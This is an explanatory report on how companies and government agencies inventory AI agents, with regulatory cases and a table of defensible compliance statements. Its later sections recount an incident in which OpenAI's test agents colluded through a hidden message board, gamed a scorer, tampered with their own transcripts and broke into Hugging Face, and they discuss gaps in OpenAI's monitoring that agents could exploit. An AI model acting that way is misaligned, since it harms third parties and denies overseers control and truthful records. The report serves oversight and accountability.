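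The 2011 guidance defines a "model" as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. An agent that scores loan applications would fit that definition, but the sales script probably would not. If none of a bank's agents fit, its model inventory can be complete without listing any of them. Giving an examiner that inventory in response to a question about AI would be misleading, even though the inventory is accurate.

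Supervisors revise this guidance, so a bank should check whether the current version covers generative AI before relying on the older definition. Because guidance is not law, examiners would normally respond to a gap by criticizing the bank's controls and telling it to fix them. Knowingly lying to a federal examiner can be a crime, but an omission is not a knowing lie if nobody knew about the agent.

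The EU AI Act partly relies on existing supervision. A bank that complies with the financial rules on internal governance also meets the Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems. It still has to assign people to oversee those systems, which it can't do for an agent it hasn't found.

### Errors in government AI inventories

US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, so outsiders can check them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 of these inventories in 2023. Five had comprehensive information about every use they listed, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was still in development, and two included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

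The 75% is the share of inventories with at least one fault, not the share of AI systems that agencies left out. Most of these faults were in existing entries. Auditors can find an empty field by reading the inventory, but they need another source to find a missing system.

In March 2026, GAO (2026) reported that the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, also omitted some of the agency's uses of AI. For this audit, GAO reviewed the agency's internal and public inventories and other agency and Treasury documents. This method can find a system that is described in another document, but it would probably miss a script that nobody had written about.

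The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 through 2024. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, its first one appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, all in early development. ExecutiveGov reports that officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that the agency had no AI uses to report. In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, citing poor documentation and staff turnover.

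A US senator questioned that silence in 2024, because officials had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programs. If the agency was using AI this way, it was wrong to believe it had nothing to report, and the missing information was already public. The people responsible for the inventory may not have known what colleagues were doing or thought it counted as AI. Based on the audit, GAO recommended clear procedures and responsibilities for reporting.

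The UK has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool in its scope. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized slow progress, noting that only 33 records had been published by that January. Nobody had compared that count with a full list of the tools that should have had a record, so the share of missing records is unknown, although 33 is a very small number for the whole of government.

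These inventories mostly cover projects that an agency chose and paid for. If agencies struggle to list those correctly, they are unlikely to do better with agents that individual employees started. A private company may be more careful than a federal agency, but usually no outside auditor publishes the mistakes in its list.

### Penalties for false statements

New York has penalized companies for certifying compliance when they had not complied. In April 2021, National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million after the Department of Financial Services found that it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication (a second check at sign-in) and had falsely certified compliance for 2019. In October 2022, EyeMed Vision Care agreed to pay $4.5 million. The department found that the company had never done an adequate risk assessment and that its certifications for several years were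 therefore improper.

The EyeMed case is the closer parallel to an undiscovered agent, because the company had certified its security without properly examining its risks. But both cases began with email account breaches and involved clear failures to do something the regulation required. A company that had searched for agents and missed one would be in a different position.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought cases over exaggerated claims about using AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely said that it used its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI for taking drive-through orders, including how much human help the AI needed. The SEC imposed no penalty.

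In those cases, companies claimed to have AI that they didn't have, or overstated what their AI did. An undiscovered agent creates the opposite problem, since the company denies having AI that it does have. The cases still matter because some of the rules involved cover careless statements as well as deliberate ones. An executive who tells investors that "people make all our hiring decisions without AI" should have evidence for it.

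These New York and SEC cases show that regulators act on false certifications and false claims about AI. None of the cases concerned an undiscovered agent, so we can only guess how regulators would treat a company that searched in good faith and missed an agent.

### A statement a company can defend

The table below compares two ways of describing the same invented company. The company has 2,000 managed laptops, of which 1,700 reported to the scanner. The search results and estimate come from the earlier capture-recapture example.

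| Part | Indefensible | Defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "All AI agents across the company" | "AI agents that use company data on the 1,700 managed laptops that reported. One person using one tool on one laptop counts as one agent." |
| Date | "We monitor AI continuously" | "We searched from November 2 to November 13, 2026. We will search again in February." |
| Methods | "We use advanced detection tools" | "We scanned the laptops and separately reviewed records of which applications could reach company data from them." |
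| Coverage | "Our inventory is complete" | "We found 165 agents and estimate that there are between 200 and 276. The total could be higher, because both searches may miss the same agents. In a separate test, our security team found 8 of 10 agents planted on laptops within 30 days." |
| Known gaps | None | "We did not cover 300 laptops that sent no report, personal devices, or agents on vendors' servers. Our scanner cannot detect agents inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, and it may miss agents that run briefly or use an unlisted relay." |
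| Control | "Every agent is under human oversight" | "Of the 165 agents, 150 have a named owner. We have switched off the other 15." |
| Hiring | "We do not use AI to screen job applicants" | "On November 16 we checked every account and application that could read job applications, and asked all 12 recruiters. We found one agent that ranked applicants and stopped it that day. We found no others." |

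The known gaps include limits that Canale and Soulis measured in their own detector. A company that uses a different detector should test it and report its gaps instead. It should also keep the scan results, the calculation and the list of planted agents so that an examiner can check each number.

The company's lawyers may dislike the defensible version of the statement because it discloses that about 73 agents are probably running undetected, and the regulator may well ask what the company plans to do about them. But the security team would have the estimate on file either way, and if the company certified a complete inventory despite that estimate, it could not claim the error was an honest mistake.

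Adding "to the best of our knowledge" to the indefensible version does not fix it, because a company that has never searched for unknown agents could sign the same sentence in good faith. A regulator can't learn from the phrase how much the company knows. The phrase is more useful when the company also describes its search.

New agents can appear at any time, so a company can defend a statement about what it found on certain dates, but not a promise about what is running now. If it later finds a second agent that was ranking applicants in November, it should correct the statement quickly. Under the EU AI Act, authorities setting a fine consider, among other factors, whether the company itself reported the infringement.

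## What AI companies know about agents in their own systems

Companies that develop AI models may start thousands of agents at once to train a new model or test what it can do. These agents are rarely missing from the records, because the developer's own software starts them and can note the model, the task and the time. Developers have more difficulty knowing what the agents do. For example, the list of runs would not show that an agent that should be working offline had reached the internet.

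In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. On July 8, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 began communicating through an improvised message board in an internal service that supplied software packages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. By July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

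Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. It adds that many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they expected a further check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

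The figure of 1,200 is probably a little low, because it covers only the main message board over about five days and agents also used smaller ones. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misstated something the agent had done, because the agent had tampered with them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, by contrast, found that none of the tampering OpenAI observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with a log the agent cannot change.

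### Who noticed, and what they concluded

People at OpenAI noticed signs of the problem several times before the attack:

| Date | Who noticed | Evidence | Conclusion at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The wider significance was not understood |
| June 27 | On-call responders | A security alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | The run did not have to stop |
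| July 5 | Incident responders | An outage and an unauthorized administrator account | Agents had compromised one internal service |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Signs of a break-in on its own systems | An agent system was responsible, but the model was unknown |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Agents were misbehaving, with no known link to Hugging Face |
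| July 20 | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI's agents were probably involved |

The responders on June 27 recognized that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders of the July 5 response did not know this. Their team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and tests resumed on July 7. Agents had set up a new board by the next day.

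Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it (Willison, 2026). On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

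The delay was nine days counting from the first break-in on July 11. It was 23 days counting from the June alert, and about eight weeks from the internal team's observation in May. A better list of agents would not have shortened the delay much, because OpenAI could have had a record of every running agent and still not known what those agents could reach. Some of its staff had the important evidence, but it didn't get to the people who could have acted on it.

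Most of these dates come from OpenAI alone. METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident or check its report, although Hugging Face's disclosure confirms the date the attack became public. OpenAI does make the unflattering admission that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response.

### A shutdown that missed one model

On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On July 29, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too.

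The July 23 report was presumably true of every run the staff knew about, but it was false as a statement about all runs. Similarly, showing that every listed agent has an owner doesn't show that the list is complete. The company also had unusually favorable conditions for a complete search, because it was looking for one family of its own models, on its own computers, during an emergency.

### What OpenAI monitors

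OpenAI had monitoring software before the attack. It reads a model's chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working on a task, and checks the model's actions. OpenAI said in an August statement that this monitoring covered "many" of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. The software did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

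*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review for METR of the system as it stood on July 21, found that training runs had gone unmonitored. OpenAI's "many" may refer to monitoring outside that system. The review also estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring when the agents ran on models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

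That percentage is a share of traffic, not of agents. Suppose 1,000 busy agents produce 90% of a company's traffic and 9,000 less active ones produce the rest. A monitor that covers only the busy agents would cover 90% of the traffic but 10% of the agents. "Eligible" also means only that the system could check the traffic, not that it did. The reviewers found several ways agents could have avoided the monitoring. OpenAI has since reported fixing those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not tested the fixes.

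OpenAI's newer statements are more specific about which models and runs they cover:

| Date of statement | Models | Activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2026 | As capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more | All reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model uses tools |
| August 26, 2026 | Astra class, a more capable group | All other use with tools as well |
| October 29, 2026 | As capable as GPT-6 Astra, or more | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation |

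Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. The October statement comes from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

The August statement sets a requirement, but the technical report published the same day describes OpenAI as still "ramping up" its monitoring, with the goal of covering all work in which a model has tools. OpenAI had therefore announced the rule by August 26, but some runs may have come under it later. The October statement describes monitoring already in place, but only for the most capable models. An agent that uses a weaker model to sort files for a research team might fall outside all three rows. OpenAI's separate monitoring of internal coding agents would cover some of these cases.

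OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reviewed the old runs with monitors it had improved after learning what to look for. A test on a new kind of misbehavior would be better evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may provide some. Under this program, announced in November, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

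In September, OpenAI began voluntarily publishing examples of its models' misbehavior. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports covering the previous six months. The number of reports does not measure how many incidents occurred or how many OpenAI's monitors missed.

### Comparing Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, Google and Meta joined OpenAI in a METR exercise that began in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. Much of that information was not public, so outsiders can't use it to calculate what share of its agents each company monitors.

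Even published percentages would be hard to compare unless the companies counted the same thing. One company could truthfully report monitoring 99% of its employees' coding sessions while leaving out its training runs. Another could report monitoring 80% of all its agents' actions, including those in training, and have much better monitoring. For a useful comparison, each company would need to state which models it includes, whether it counts training and testing, whether it measures agents, sessions or traffic, and how many of the eligible runs its monitors checked.

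### What California requires

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. It covers internal use explicitly. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally
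- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't require a count of agents, so a developer could send accurate summaries every three months without reporting how many agents it runs or what share it monitors.

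One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated scorer during a hacking test. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether the scorer counts as a control and whether the test was designed to provoke deception.

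The deadline also depends on what counts as discovery. If the July incident qualifies and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the 15-day deadline was August 4. If the internal team's observation in late May had counted as a reportable discovery, the deadline would have been around June 10, a month before the attack. A company has more time to report when staff fail to pass on a warning, if discovery counts only once its leaders know.

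SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that says "We monitor all training runs of these models" could defend that statement more easily if it had compared its monitoring records with an independent list, such as the bills or schedules for its computers.

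### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must notify the European Commission about them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, gives developers five days to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

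These duties apply less clearly to internal use than California's do. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Its introductory text also excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Most of the agents' activity in July came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, which supports an exemption. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was selling access to, although the agents in the test had fewer safeguards than customers get. The research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan such a test, but its agents reached another company's working systems, and it would be odd if a developer had fewer duties because it had failed to isolate its agents.

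### The California lawsuit and the European inquiries

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), but it has yet to prove this. OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack and that its staff missed early signs, but neither admission establishes that the company broke the law.

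By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the tests.

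Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The attack on Hugging Face took place three weeks earlier, so OpenAI may also dispute whether those fines can apply. The Commission can still ask what the company has done since, including which of its agents it monitors and how it knows the list is complete.
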